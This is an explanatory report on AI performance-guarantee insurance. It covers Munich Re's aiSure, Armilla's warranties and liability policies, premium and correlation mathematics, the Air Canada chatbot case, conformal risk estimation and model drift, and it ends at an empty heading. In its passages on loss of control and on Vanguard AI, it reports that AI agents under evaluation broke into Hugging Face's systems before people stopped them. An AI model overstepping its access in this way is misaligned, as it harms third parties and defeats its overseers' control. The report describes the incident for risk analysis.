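# AI performance-guarantee insurance and what it leaves out about catastrophic risk

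## The insurance ideas behind the question

AI performance insurance pays out when an AI system falls short of an agreed level of accuracy. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (an insurer of other insurers), wrote its first AI policy in 2018 for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Another firm, Armilla, now sells related warranties and liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers can influence how companies build and use AI by charging more for riskier systems, setting conditions for cover and refusing to cover some losses.

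How far that influence could reach depends on which failures the insurer is pricing. Suppose a bank buys a fraud detector that the vendor promises will miss no more than 5% of fraudulent payments, and over the year it misses 6%. If the bank faces 10,000 fraudulent payments averaging $1,000 each, the detector lets through 600 instead of the 500 the bank had planned for, and the extra 100 cost the bank $100,000. Both parties expected some errors. Anyone with the bank's records can count them, and next year's payments will provide thousands more data points.

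A general-purpose AI model can write text and code and operate a computer. Suppose someone uses one to help make a biological weapon, and thousands of people die. An insurer has no set of similar cases from which to estimate how often this happens, and the victims had no contract with the developer or anyone else involved. Does a price an insurer derives from missed frauds carry any information about such a disaster?

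### What goes into a premium

Insurance moves a risk from the buyer to a company that pools it with many others. The buyer pays a premium based mainly on the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose an insurer judges that the fraud detector has a 90% chance of performing as guaranteed, a 9% chance of costing the bank an extra $100,000 and a 1% chance of failing badly and costing the bank $600,000. The expected loss is 0.09 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $600,000, or $15,000 a year.

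Policies rarely cover the whole of a loss. The buyer pays the first part, the deductible, and the insurer pays no more than a maximum, the limit. With a deductible of $20,000 and a limit of $500,000, the insurer would pay $80,000 in the milder bad year and $500,000 in the worse one, so its expected payment falls to $12,200. The premium will be higher because it also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit and the cost of the capital it holds against bad years. That capital can be large, since regulators typically require enough to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a study of AI insurance, and its lead author works at an AI insurance company.

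The limit also determines how much the price reflects tail risk, the part of a loss distribution made up of rare, very large losses. Suppose the same policy covered a product that, in addition to the risks above, had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm to the world would rise by $100,000 a year, more than six times the expected harm from all the other risks combined. The insurer's expected payment would rise by $5 a year, since it would never owe more than $500,000.

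Buyers complicate these sums by reacting to the cover and its price. Someone who no longer bears a loss may take less trouble to prevent it, which insurers call moral hazard. The deductible exists partly to leave the buyer bearing some of the loss. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US insurance regulators, describes adverse selection as the tendency of people who know they are likelier than average to suffer a loss to want more cover. If everyone pays the same rate, careful buyers see that they are overpaying and leave, and the insurer keeps the bad risks. Both problems give the insurer a reason to inspect its customers and charge them according to what it finds.

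### Why many small losses are easier than one shared one

An insurer can live with not knowing which customers will suffer losses, provided it knows roughly how many will. A manual for British tax officials, HMRC's *Economic basis of insurance*, has a simple example. Thieves steal one car in ten each year, and each theft is independent of the others. An insurer with ten cars on its books expects one theft, but it has about a one-in-four chance of two or more, which would at least double its bill. With 100,000 cars it expects 10,000 thefts, and the true number will very probably fall between 9,800 and 10,200. (HMRC puts the chance of going over at about 1%. The exact figure is nearer 1.7%, which leaves the lesson intact.)

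The average of many independent losses of the same kind settles close to the expected loss, a result called the law of large numbers. The standard deviation of a loss measures how widely it varies around its average. If it is σ for one policy, it is σ/√n for the average loss across n independent policies. For a 10% chance of losing $100, the expected loss is $10 and σ is $30, so the standard deviation of the average loss is $3 across a hundred policies and about nine cents across a hundred thousand.

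This reasoning assumes that losses are independent. World Finance's *Correlated risks*, an edited encyclopedia entry, gives the example of an insurer that sells two policies, each with the same 10% chance of a $100 loss. The expected total is $20 whether or not the losses are linked, but the chance of paying both claims is 1% if they are independent and 10% if one event causes both, as an earthquake would for neighbouring houses. An insurer that dislikes large swings in its losses will therefore charge more for the linked pair.

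Selling more policies does not cure this. When every pair of losses has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) is

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As n grows, the left-hand term shrinks towards zero and the other rises towards ρσ². In the example above, a correlation of just 0.01 keeps the standard deviation from falling below about $3 per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. A book of 100,000 such policies is therefore about as steady as a book of 100 independent ones.

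Insurers call the build-up of linked losses accumulation, and they have good reason to worry about it with AI. Three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure Trout and colleagues cite, so a defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Losses can also accumulate with modest products. If fifty banks use the same fraud detector and criminals find a way round it, all fifty will miss their targets in the same month.

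### Who gets the money, and for what

Several kinds of insurance contract could pay out when the bank's detector falls short. The bank might hold first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses, here the money that went to fraudsters. Liability cover pays when someone else has a legal claim against the policyholder. If the detector wrongly froze a customer's account and the customer sued, the bank's liability insurer would pay the damages and usually the legal fees. Liability cover depends on a claim and on the law of fault, which is still unsettled for AI.

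A warranty is a promise from the seller. An AI performance guarantee is a warranty that a system will meet a stated measure of accuracy, with compensation if it does not. The vendor owes the compensation, but an insurer may cover it, which gives the buyer less reason to worry about whether a small software company could afford to pay. Other trades have long used this arrangement. For example, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) lists a type of policy that covers everything a provider of service contracts has promised its customers.

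Another option is index insurance, which pays when a measurement such as rainfall or earthquake magnitude crosses a threshold, regardless of how much the policyholder lost. Crossing the threshold is the policy's trigger, the general term for the event or measurement that makes a policy pay. A policy on the detector might pay $100,000 for each percentage point of missed fraud above 5%. Nobody would need to argue about the size of the loss, and the bank would still have good reason to keep it small. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment will differ from the true loss. The bank would profit if the extra missed frauds were all tiny, but the payment would fall far short of its loss if one of them were enormous.

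Of these contracts, only liability cover is designed to pay strangers, such as the victims of the biological attack. Whether it would pay them depends on the wording. Affirmative cover expressly includes AI failures, while an exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy. Many older policies do neither, which insurers call silent cover, so the parties have to dispute what the wording means. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) was silent, and nobody had set a price for it.

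### Errors, misuse and loss of control

Munich Re treats errors as a statistical certainty in even the best model. It is concerned with whether the error rate will stay steady after the sale. One reason it may not is drift, a fall in a model's accuracy because the input data, or the relationship the model learned, has changed since its developers tested it. For example, the bank may start serving a new country where ordinary payments look different, or fraudsters may learn to imitate the habits of good customers, so that a pattern that used to indicate honesty no longer does.

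The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, classifies both unreliable performance and loss of control as malfunctions. It separately classifies malicious use, or misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. This covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. A misused model may be working perfectly, in the sense that it gives accurate answers to the person asking.

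Loss of control is harder to define. In the broad sense, it means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the system is outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds that the loss can involve one system or many and can be accidental or intentional. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, limits the term to catastrophic or existential cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

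Events in 2026 made the choice of definition matter. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September press release on the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer depend on being able to steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. People did stop the agents. An insurer using the broad sense might well count the episode as a loss of control, but one using the emergency-response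 definition would not.

"Catastrophic" also needs a number. Insurers use it for rare losses from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upwards, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues reserve "societal-scale" for losses over $50 billion, which they think private insurers could hardly cover, and warn that people in AI policy often call losses that large "catastrophic". California's legal threshold falls in between. Its law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, also limits the kind of incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or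 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A $300 million loss is therefore catastrophic to an insurer but too small for California's property test, and a detector that only misses too many frauds would not meet the law's definition however much money the bank lost.

### Insurance as a benefit of membership

This could matter to a safety coalition, a group of AI developers that agree to common safety practices and want others to join. Members spend money and may lose time, since they may have to run extra tests or delay a release while a rival outside the group goes ahead. Cheaper or better insurance could make up for some of that if outsiders could not get it. "Better" might mean a higher limit or fewer exclusions, which a large developer may value more than a discount. Cyber insurance is a partial precedent. Tomei and colleagues point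 out that cyber insurers reduce premiums for good security and turn away firms whose security is too weak. But the insurance benefit serves the coalition's purpose only if the terms depend on the risks the coalition exists to reduce. Suppose members must block requests for help with pathogens and test whether their agents can escape supervision. If the insurer looks only at error rates on ordinary tasks, a member that does both pays the same as an outsider with an equal error rate, and more than a careless outsider whose product is more accurate.

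## What AI performance policies cover and when they pay

Munich Re launched its AI cover, aiSure, at the end of 2018 and found few buyers at first, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022). Demand grew as more companies used machine learning, and in 2021 Munich Re set up a dedicated AI insurance team. The contract is slightly older than the launch. In April 2018, Intelligent Insurer (2018) reported a partnership between Munich Re and Fraugster, a Berlin company whose software screened online card payments for fraud. Fraugster was probably the client for the anti-fraud policy that Munich Re counts as its first, although Munich Re does not name the client.

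### From a promise to a payment

When a cardholder disputes a payment as fraudulent, the bank usually takes the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Merchants hired Fraugster to reduce chargebacks, but they could not easily tell in advance how well its software would work on their own sales. Fraugster therefore offered them a performance guarantee, described in Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021). After Munich Re's data scientists examined the software, Fraugster promised to compensate clients whose chargeback rate was higher than expected. Great Lakes Insurance, a Munich Re subsidiary that insures businesses directly, agreed to reimburse Fraugster for those payments.

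Suppose a merchant takes $10 million a year in card payments, and Fraugster guarantees that chargebacks will stay below 0.5% of that, or $50,000. If they reach 0.8%, or $80,000, by the end of the year, Fraugster owes the merchant the extra $30,000 and claims it back from its insurer, Great Lakes, less any deductible. Both the guarantee and the insurance depend on the chargeback rate, which the merchant would track anyway, and neither requires proof that Fraugster was careless.

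The merchant still bears the first $50,000 because those errors were expected. In *Insuring AI*, a talk to actuaries, Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI in North America describes the business as insuring "the risk of errors above expectation" (Prosiegel, 2023). He compares it to reinsurance, in which a reinsurer takes on a portfolio of policies and worries about claims exceeding the expected level. An insurer of AI does the same with a portfolio of predictions.

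Some vendors promise more than that. FUGU, an Israeli fraud-prevention company, reimburses clients for the value of any payment that its software accepts and that proves fraudulent, according to Jimenez-Sanchez (2023), in *Munich Re to insure Israeli startup's fraud prevention solution*. Munich Re's *Artificial intelligence improves security of e-commerce* describes the Fraugster deal in a similar way. It says Fraugster is liable for the client's costs whenever the system passes a fraudulent transaction as legitimate, and it doesn't mention an expected rate. The terms may have changed between the two accounts of the deal. Under such guarantees, the vendor or its insurer pays for ordinary errors as well as unexpected ones, but the value of each transaction keeps each payment small.

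TWAICE, a German company that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries, has a different payout formula. Testing a battery by hand usually means taking it out of the vehicle, so TWAICE builds a computer simulation of each battery and keeps updating it from operating data. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Carrier Management that if an estimate is off by more than 2%, customers receive eight times what they paid. The magazine added "for the battery" in brackets, but TWAICE says the payout is eight times the price of the analytics. A customer that spent €1,000 on analytics would get €8,000, whether the bad estimate caused it no loss or led it to scrap a warehouse of good batteries. This is close to index insurance and has the same basis risk.

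### Which versions need a lawsuit

The "contractual liabilities" version of aiSure covers guarantees like these. Munich Re sells three other versions, and they differ in whether anyone has to go to court.

| Version of aiSure | Who buys it | What makes it pay | Lawsuit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual liabilities | The vendor of an AI system | The system misses the level the vendor guaranteed | No |
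| Own damages | A company using AI in its own operations | The model underperforms and the company loses money | No |
| General liability | A vendor or user | Someone sues over discrimination or another harm from AI | Yes |
| Intellectual property | A vendor or user of generative AI | Someone sues because AI output is too similar to a protected work | Yes |

The own-damages version exists because a company that builds its own model has no vendor to guarantee the model's performance. One of Munich Re's examples is a carmaker that uses AI for the final quality check before cars leave the factory. If the model's error rate rises above the agreed threshold and substandard cars reach the dealers, the policy covers the carmaker's loss.

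Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes an unnamed large regional bank that used to send out valuers before granting mortgages. The bank's professional indemnity insurance protected it if they set a value too high. The bank now wants its own AI models to do the job. Munich Re reviews the models and covers the bank's losses if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That is a sensible standard for a bank deciding whether to replace people with software, but it must be much harder to check than a chargeback rate, because competent valuers often disagree about the same house. Munich Re does not explain how the parties would settle what a human valuer would have said.

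The other two versions work like ordinary liability insurance, and only they can help someone outside the contract. An employer might need the general liability version if rejected applicants sue over a model that screens job applications. The intellectual property version also pays the legal costs of defending a claim. Munich Re says on the same page that its AI policies "require no legal liability element", but this can only be true of the first two versions.

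### The Mosaic partnership

In February 2026 Mosaic, a Bermuda-based specialist insurer, began selling a version called Mosaic x aiSure. It covers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026). Mosaic's cyber underwriters sell the policies and decide whom to insure, while Munich Re supplies technical expertise and works on the reinsurance.

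Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, says in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that each policy takes its performance threshold from the guarantee the vendor has given its own customer. For example, a property valuation model might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, or a fraud detector might have to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurer wants past data comparing the model's predictions with what actually happened, to judge whether the guarantee is realistic. Once the policy starts, the same kind of comparison shows whether the model is meeting the guarantee. *AI & machine learning insurance*, from Superscript, a British broker that offers aiSure, describes agreeing the measures through a written questionnaire and then about three calls between the insurer and the vendor's technical team.

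Souter reports in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* that a customer does not have to allege negligence. Bertram told him that the cover is "parametric-like" but still based on indemnity. "Parametric" is another word for index insurance, so the policy is a hybrid. Missing the threshold triggers payment, but the insurer pays the actual financial loss instead of a sum fixed in advance. For example, if a mortgage lender's valuation model consistently sets prices too high, sale prices will show fairly quickly that the model has missed its target. What the lender lost by lending too much may not be clear until borrowers default and it has to sell their homes. Mosaic promises quick settlement without lengthy investigations, which is more plausible for confirming the trigger than for measuring the loss.

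The policy supplements two that a technology company probably already has. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and similar attacks, and technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that a company did its professional work badly. The AI policy leaves outages, breaches and negligent deployment to those two. Bertram says his product is about "whether the AI's outputs are actually accurate".

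### Frequent events of low severity

Munich Re's *aiSure™* contrasts the company's AI insurance with casualty policies that protect against catastrophic loss. Unexpected errors in daily business use trigger the AI cover, which makes it "suited to covering high frequency, low severity events". The company adds that these events can together cause a significant loss or lead to a class action, so "low severity" describes each error and not necessarily the total loss.

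Most of the clients on the same page fit that description. LiveEO checks satellite images for deforestation. Barkr values luxury goods used as loan collateral and pays the difference when it gets a price wrong, and Munich Re covers Barkr. Two other clients sell products that protect people against severe events. SeismicAI runs an earthquake warning system with a performance guarantee, and Deep Instinct makes software that blocks ransomware. An insurer backing such a product can still base its terms on how reliably the product detects those events.

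The ransomware example also shows how a performance policy can pay out after a crime. A successful crime counts as an error if the AI's job was to stop it, but not if the criminals used an AI system as a tool to commit it.

### Armilla's warranty

Armilla, a Canadian company, is a managing general agent, meaning it designs policies and selects customers while other insurers carry the risk. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, says in *Armilla AI* that the company developed a product warranty and a liability policy during a 2023 Lloyd's accelerator programme.

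Armilla's early warranty was essentially a money-back guarantee. The broker One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) sets out the terms. Armilla tests a vendor's model and writes a report on its performance and fairness. A company that buys the model can then buy the warranty. If the model falls short, the buyer notifies the vendor, gives it time to fix the problem and, if that fails, claims from Armilla. There is no deductible, and the limit is the annual cost of the model. A company with a $200,000 subscription would pay $6,000 to $10,000 for the cover, plus an assessment fee, and could recover at most $200,000. When Mosaic launched its own cover, it pointed out that undetected fraud or legal liabilities can cost more than the software did, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*.

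The sample terms also have a long list of exclusions. The warranty does not cover outages, models given data that is incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla tested, or models the vendor has modified in a way that changes their tested performance. The exclusion for modified models would be a problem for products that are updated often. The terms also exclude failures caused by cyberattacks or adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model go wrong), any use that breaks the vendor's terms of service, and failures arising from terrorism or from the use or threat of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

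Armilla now sells the warranty to vendors as Armilla Guaranteed. The vendor writes a performance threshold into its sales contract, and the warranty pays for the remedy if the product misses it. One client was MKIII, whose model predicts loan defaults for American credit unions and draws on more than 5 million past loans. If accuracy drops below the thresholds Armilla has verified, the warranty compensates for verified losses, according to Armilla (2025). Munich Re also lists MKIII as a client and says its cover includes losses from drift and from changes in how borrowers behave. That promise is valuable but risky to make, since a recession could change borrowers' behaviour at every credit union using the model in the same few months.

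The threshold can apply to something other than accuracy on ordinary tasks. In one example from Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*, the vendor of an assistant for a bank's financial advisers used the warranty to support promises about data security, including resistance to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Armilla does not give the threshold or explain how it tested the assistant, but the example shows that an insurer can tie a payout to a measure of how well a model resists misuse, at least in one narrow setting.

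### Armilla's liability policies

In April 2025 Armilla launched a liability policy with Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's. The policy expressly covers the policyholder's legal costs and liabilities when an AI system fails to perform as intended, according to Armilla (2025). *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla, adds that the insurer would pay for a mistake only if it judged that the system had performed below initial expectations. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time at first and only 85% of the time later.

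This policy paid only if someone made a legal claim and the model had got worse, whereas a warranty or an ordinary liability policy has only one such condition. It was still better than what many companies had. A broker told the newspaper that a general technology policy worth up to $5 million might pay no more than $25,000 for AI-related liabilities.

In January 2026, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and announced a wider list of covered failures, including defamation, leaks of private data, property damage and mistakes by AI agents (Armilla, 2026). The policy can also pay for defence against regulators' investigations, and for fines where the law allows them to be insured. The $25 million is the total across all of an organisation's models. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives a limit of $5 million for any one model, which matters for a company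 with one main product.

In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla combined their policies in a package called Vanguard AI. Chaucer covers cyber incidents and technology failures, and Armilla covers losses from an AI model's behaviour when no cyber event has occurred. Each part has its own limit, so a large AI claim does not reduce the cover available for a data breach. Armilla (2026) says that when an incident involves both parts, they share the cost under rules agreed in advance. Those rules could matter a good deal if an AI agent broke into another company's systems, as agents did at Hugging Face, because the agent's behaviour would itself be the cyber event.

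By June 2026, Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) matched the company's two products to two clauses that large customers now put in their contracts. The liability policy backs an indemnity, in which the vendor agrees to bear the customer's losses from harmful output. The warranty backs a promise about performance. Many of these promises fall outside ordinary E&O policies, which usually exclude liabilities that a company takes on by contract. According to Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, Chaucer backs both products, Axis and Convex back only the liability policy, and Greenlight Re and Swiss Re back the warranty.

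### One wrong answer at Air Canada

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal member found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

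The case concerned one answer. The chatbot's overall accuracy played no part in the decision, and Air Canada did not explain what kind of system it was. Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered the airline's loss if the chatbot had been found to perform worse than expected. However, a chatbot can cause such a loss while performing as well as expected. If a vendor guarantees 95% accuracy and the chatbot correctly answers 96% of 100,000 questions in a year, it still gives 4,000 wrong answers, any of which could lead to a case like Moffatt's. The warranty pays nothing because the chatbot exceeded the guaranteed accuracy, and a liability policy that requires a fall in performance pays nothing either. Only a liability policy without that requirement would help, and its deductible would have to be very low to cover a claim for C$650.88.

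If accuracy falls to 85%, with 15,000 wrong answers, and the annoyed customers go elsewhere without suing, the warranty compensates the airline for its losses and neither liability policy pays. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners explains that a warranty pays when a chatbot operates outside its defined limits and causes a loss, whereas under a typical E&O policy the customer would have to sue the technology provider.

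Armilla may since have relaxed its condition. Its January 2026 announcement lists "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance" as causes of a covered loss, and the "or" suggests that a bad answer might be enough. But Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* treats errors and hallucinations as examples of underperformance, which is closer to the earlier position. The company's current scenarios also differ on whether a metric is needed. In one, a purchasing agent falls below an order-accuracy figure written into the policy, called a Model Metric. In another, a retailer's chatbot starts quoting a refund policy that does not exist, customers bring a class action, and Armilla pays the settlement, but the scenario doesn't mention a metric. Armilla warns that cover depends on the wording of the policy issued, so a buyer worried about a case like Air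 Canada's would have to check that wording.

If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions, one more wrong answer lowers its accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point. That change is too small to set off a trigger based on average accuracy, however much damage the answer did.

### Small limits and no public claims record

The coverage available is useful to a software company but small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Armilla's limit is $25 million, or $5 million for a single model. These amounts are 2.5% and 0.5% of the $1 billion in property damage used in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Mosaic's limit of 15 million falls between the two. Munich Re advertises flexible limits for aiSure but doesn't give a maximum.

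Eight years after the first policy, outsiders cannot tell how often insured systems miss their thresholds or how often the parties dispute the measurement. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover already has claims experience behind it, but he gave no numbers, and no figures for aiSure payouts seem to be public. Armilla explains its liability policy with scenarios it labels as illustrative and does not present paid claims alongside them. Thaler (2025) reports in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims* that the company's founder, Karthik Ramakrishnan, says it can estimate the probability that a model will fail by examining the model itself. That may be right, but the obvious way to check it would be against a record of claims.

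## How insurers price a measured error rate

With few past claims to learn from, an insurer has to base the price of a performance policy on the AI model itself. Munich Re sets its premiums according to the model's quality and the stability of its performance. Its data scientists first review how the client built the model, looking for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform. To calculate the premium, the insurer converts errors into money, applies the threshold and the limit, and adds its costs and a margin.

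### Reviewing the model and its record

Deighan and Diesinger interviewed Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter in Munich Re's AI team, for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (2025). He said his team was still examining every case individually, although Munich Re says it has developed methods for pricing performance risk automatically and in real time.

The review covers the client's staff as well as its software. Prosiegel says the things Munich Re assesses include the business problem, the data, the training, monitoring and updating. For the performance record, he lists stress tests and how performance varies over time and across subsets of the data. A detector that misses 4% of frauds every month is a better risk than one that misses 1% in some months and 9% in others, even if their yearly averages are equal.

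The insurer and the client also have to agree on the uses for which the model is valid. Munich Re does not guarantee performance outside those uses, according to the technology publication Emerj. A detector tested on card payments in Germany would need a new assessment before the guarantee could cover bank transfers in Brazil.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a vendor tests its fraud detector on 2,000 past frauds that were not in the training data, and the detector misses 80 of them, or 4%. The vendor guarantees a bank that the detector will miss no more than 5%. The bank expects 2,000 frauds next year, each worth €500, and the insurer will pay €500 for each miss beyond the first 100.

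If the true miss rate is 4% and the frauds are independent, the number of misses in 2,000 has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 8.8. This variation affects the insurer twice, because the vendor may have been lucky in the test and the bank may be unlucky next year. The combined standard deviation is about 12.4. A breach requires at least 101 misses, 21 more than expected, and the chance of that is about 5% under a bell-curve approximation. An insurer that treated the measured 4% as exact would estimate the chance at only 1%.

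Most of these breaches would be small. Averaged over all years, including the great majority with no breach, the detector exceeds the threshold by about 0.28 misses, so the expected payout is about €140. (The true distribution is slightly lopsided towards bad years, which brings the figure closer to €180.)

The calculation depends heavily on the frauds being independent. If criminals instead commit similar frauds in batches of ten, and the detector catches or misses each batch as a whole, the test amounts to only 200 independent trials. The standard deviation rises to about 39 and the expected payout to around €4,000, although the vendor still reports 80 misses out of 2,000. The insurer therefore has good reason to ask for the individual results, with dates, as well as the average.

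### Munich Re's two papers

Counting misses works when somebody knows the right answer in every test case, but an insurer may have only a limited number of cases with known answers and a large number of inputs without them. Munich Re's FAQ points to two research papers that address this problem by adapting a technique called conformal prediction. Normally the user chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and gets back a range of answers that contains the truth at least that often. In the two papers, the user instead starts with the range of answers that would count as correct and estimates how often the truth will fall outside it.

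Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, apply this to models that predict a number, such as battery health. They estimate the probability P(|Y − Ŷ| > τ), where Y is the true value, Ŷ is the model's prediction and τ is the largest acceptable error. The method needs a calibration set, a group of cases with known answers that the model did not train on. In its simplest form, it is close to counting. If the model was off by more than τ in 12 of 300 calibration cases, the estimated failure rate is about 4%. When the acceptable error varies from case to case, or the inputs have changed since calibration, the method produces a separate estimate for each new input and averages them, without requiring the right answers for those inputs.

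Singh and colleagues prove that their estimate is conservative: on average, it is no lower than the true failure rate. For versions that reuse the training data for calibration, they prove this only for twice the estimate. They don't have to assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape, but they do assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases or differ from them in a known way. Because the guarantee holds only on average, an estimate from one unlucky calibration set can still be too low. The model's error rate may also be much higher for some customers than overall, which matters if the insured bank mostly serves them.

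The researchers tested the method on simulated data so they could calculate the true failure rate. The number to be predicted averaged about 85, and an error of more than 10 counted as a failure. They tried four kinds of model on datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, with 100 random splits of the data each time. On average, the estimates were always conservative. Individual estimates varied more when the dataset was small or the model was poor.

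*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) considers models that choose a label from a list. These models already attach a probability to each label, so an insurer could treat a 97% probability for the chosen label as a 3% chance of error, and average these chances across cases to estimate the error rate. But the probabilities for the chosen labels are often too high. Calibration methods correct for this by checking the probabilities against known answers. Histogram binning, for example, groups the cases in which the model gave a probability of about 90%, and replaces that figure with the share of them in which it was right.

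The paper compares such methods with a reversed form of conformal prediction. For each calibration case, the researchers add up the model's label probabilities, from the highest down, until they reach the true label. The total is that case's score. If the model gives its top label for a new image a probability of 70%, and about a tenth of the calibration scores are above 0.7, the estimated chance that the model has mislabelled the image is about 10%. The researchers average these chances over all the new images to get an overall error rate.

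The methods were tested on five image collections, using decision-tree models and neural networks, and none was best on all five. The conformal method generally did best on the three collections with fewer labels. Histogram binning did best on the other two, where the conformal method overestimated the risk. An overestimate makes the vendor's premium too high, whereas an underestimate leaves the insurer with losses it hasn't charged for. Isotonic regression, a related but more flexible method than histogram binning, was often accurate, but when it was wrong it usually underestimated the risk. The conformal method also worked well with small calibration sets, whereas on one collection isotonic regression was only half as accurate with 2,500 calibration cases as with 7,500.

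The models' first choices were right between 2% and 88% of the time, so most of these experiments involved far more errors than a fraud vendor would guarantee. Neither paper calculates a premium. Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in the company's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that Munich Re uses its research in pricing, but he doesn't say how much weight the research gets. Ghandwani and colleagues acknowledge that most practical problems involve drift and that their method does not yet handle it.

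### Two forms of drift

Let P(X) be the distribution of the inputs a model receives, and P(Y | X) the distribution of true answers for a given input. Prosiegel divides drift into two kinds:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes, and P(Y | X) stays the same. The model meets a different mix of cases, but the right answer to each is what it always was.
- **Concept drift:** P(Y | X) changes. The right answer to the same input is now different.

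An insurer can sometimes correct for covariate shift. Suppose a battery model makes unacceptable errors on 2% of batteries in mild climates and 12% in hot ones. If 80% of the test batteries were in mild climates, the overall error rate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12%, or 4%. If the customer's batteries are split evenly between the two climates, the rate will be 7%, although the model is no worse at judging any particular battery. The insurer can calculate the new rate before the policy starts by weighting each hot-climate test result by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each mild-climate result by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

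Singh and colleagues tested this kind of weighting in their simulation. Under a strong shift, methods that ignored the shift underestimated the risk. The weighted methods were conservative on average, though their estimates varied widely. The researchers knew the correct weights, which an insurer would have to estimate. Weighting also can't help if the test included no hot-climate batteries.

Concept drift is harder to deal with because the old answers are no longer reliable. Bärnreuther's example is a company that lost over $300 million because its AI kept overvaluing houses after prices had dropped. A house of the same size, age and location was now worth less. Reweighting old sales would not have revealed this, since they all took place at the old prices. Singh and colleagues leave arbitrary shifts like this to future work and note that markets and customers' behaviour can change abruptly.

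Bärnreuther also told Deighan and Diesinger about a case in which Munich Re itself had several small losses. It had insured a fraud model that treated short-notice hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. During the Covid lockdowns, ordinary customers started booking at short notice too. The model began to miss more frauds and flag more honest customers, and the client could not retrain it quickly enough. Both kinds of drift probably occurred, since customers were making different bookings and a late booking was no longer as strong a sign of fraud.

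Michael Berger, then head of the team, described the causes of its claims in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). In one case, a fraud model happened to receive more difficult examples than its training data had contained. In another, the relationship between inputs and answers changed (drift), the client's monitoring didn't detect this fast enough, and restoring the model's performance took a couple of months. Berger said none of the losses had come from a mistake by the client's data scientists. He gave no totals, so readers can't tell whether chance or drift has cost Munich Re more.

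### Putting a price on drift

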